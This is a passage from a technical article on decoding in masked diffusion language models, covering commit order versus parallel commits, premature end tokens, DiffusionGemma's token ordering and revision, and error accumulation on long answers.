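Makarov and colleagues studied masked models that never revise a token. The usual program looks at a window of masked positions and commits every token with a probability of at least 0.9. If no token qualifies, a fallback rule commits the single most probable token, wherever it is. A token can therefore become permanent before the model has filled in the text to its left.

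Such a program could make mistakes because it commits several tokens at once or because it commits them in a bad order. The researchers varied each independently to separate the two effects. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent. "Leftmost first" means that the program commits only tokens that directly follow the finished text.

| Model (window in tokens) | Most confident first, several per pass | Most confident first, one per pass | Leftmost first, one per pass | Leftmost first, several per pass |
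|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 3 billion parameters (128) | 79.1 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 87.6 |
| Nemotron, 3 billion parameters (256) | 54.5 | 55.0 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Nemotron, 8 billion parameters (128) | 87.3 | 86.7 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 7 billion parameters (128) | 79.4 | 82.0 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters (256) | 35.5 | 36.2 | 82.2 | 82.3 |

Changing the order made a difference of 3 to 46 points, whereas committing one token per pass instead of several changed accuracy by at most two points. The small loss in accuracy from parallelism makes sense because tokens with a probability of 0.9 or more are unlikely to conflict. The loss was larger on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, reaching 5.7 points for Fast-dLLM v2.

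The most damaging mistake was committing the end token too early. When the model was unsure about everything, the fallback often placed the end token far ahead of the text, and the reasoning had to fit into the space that was left. In the smaller Nemotron model with a window of 256, only 26% of the answers cut short this way were correct. When the program could place the end token only next to the finished text, the model solved 89% of the same problems. This restriction recovered nearly all the lost accuracy for Nemotron, about half for LLaDA and almost none for Fast-dLLM v2, whose losses came mostly from ordinary words committed too early.

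The researchers also traced individual failures and found that fallback commits made up 11% to 35% of all commits but started 61% to 72% of the failures that strict left-to-right writing avoided. They then replayed wrong answers, changing only the step where each answer first departed from the left-to-right version, so that the program committed leftmost first. This repaired 24% to 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 6% to 29% when they changed a similar earlier step. The replays covered only two of the four models, but they are good evidence that one early commit can decide the outcome.

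When the models committed only tokens next to the finished text, they still produced at least 92% as many tokens per pass as under the usual rule in all 34 settings, because they seldom assigned high confidence to tokens much further ahead.

The main limitation is the width of the windows. Nemotron was trained on blocks of 32 tokens, and at that width the smaller model scored 87.6% with the usual rule and 88.1% with leftmost first. The tasks also had answers that people normally write from left to right. In Sudoku or the star-graph task, being free to start elsewhere helps.

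### How DiffusionGemma orders its tokens

DiffusionGemma can revise tokens, so writing from left to right is less necessary. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma's program first accepted each token in 600 answers, 100 for each of six kinds of task. They measured the order with Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of tokens. It is 1 if the left token is always accepted first, 0 if there is no overall tendency and −1 if the right token is always accepted first.

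| Task | Kendall's tau | Tokens accepted per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 |
| Data in a fixed format (JSON) | −0.04 | 8.5 |

DiffusionGemma therefore writes only partly from left to right. For comparison, a program that filled in consecutive groups of 16 tokens in strict order would have a tau of about 0.95 on the mathematics, code and open-ended tasks. The order is more regular at a larger scale. When the researchers grouped the tokens of the mathematics answers into stretches of 64, tau rose to 0.91. Data in a fixed format showed almost no left-to-right order, probably because the prompt already determines most of the structure.

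These figures describe the first time the program accepted a token. In 380 of the 600 answers, it later withdrew at least one acceptance. Makarov and colleagues found that tokens accepted while the text before them was unfinished were 1.3 to 6.2 times as likely to change as tokens next to the finished text. Freezing only the first group lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while freezing only the second lowered it by 0.4. Part of the difference arises because the first group contains most of the tokens, but freezing an equally large random set lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

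### What happens with fewer passes

The clearest sign that DiffusionGemma needs its earlier outputs is that, before the reinforcement-learning stage, it did better with more passes. A limit of 48 passes per block often led to the repetition loops described earlier, and scores kept improving up to 192 passes, or about 1.3 tokens per pass. Google DeepMind describes generation at that point as roughly autoregressive, though the tokens can come in any order.

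After reinforcement learning, scores rose until about 48 passes but improved little after that. The training made the model's predictions more certain, which left fewer alternatives for each pass to mix up. Distilled data helped one-pass translation models for the same reason. So the model still depends on its earlier drafts, but it needs fewer of them.

### What would count as escaping error accumulation?

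A model that revises its drafts can still accumulate errors. To avoid this, it would have to keep its error rate per token from rising as answers get longer, on tasks whose difficulty per step stays the same. That error rate would have to include mistakes in finished blocks, because the model conditions on those blocks when it generates later ones, just as an autoregressive model conditions on its prefix.

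None of the systems above has shown this. Pei and colleagues reduced the rise in exposure bias but did not eliminate it. Yu and colleagues improved accuracy on answers of at most 512 tokens. Google DeepMind reports one score per test and does not separate short answers from long ones.

Google DeepMind's figures allow a rough comparison between DiffusionGemma writing in blocks and writing one token at a time. On the six tests where its block-mode answers averaged fewer than 1,500 tokens, block mode scored 1.8 points lower on average. On the seven text-only tests where they averaged more than 3,500 tokens, it scored 7.6 points lower on average. The second group excludes Codeforces, a programming test scored as a rating instead of out of 100.

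The tests with long answers are also harder, so this doesn't prove that length causes the gap. But there is no sign here that revision within a block protects long answers better than writing one token at a time. A cleaner test would have both modes repeat the same simple operation, such as adding longer and longer numbers, and compare how quickly accuracy falls.
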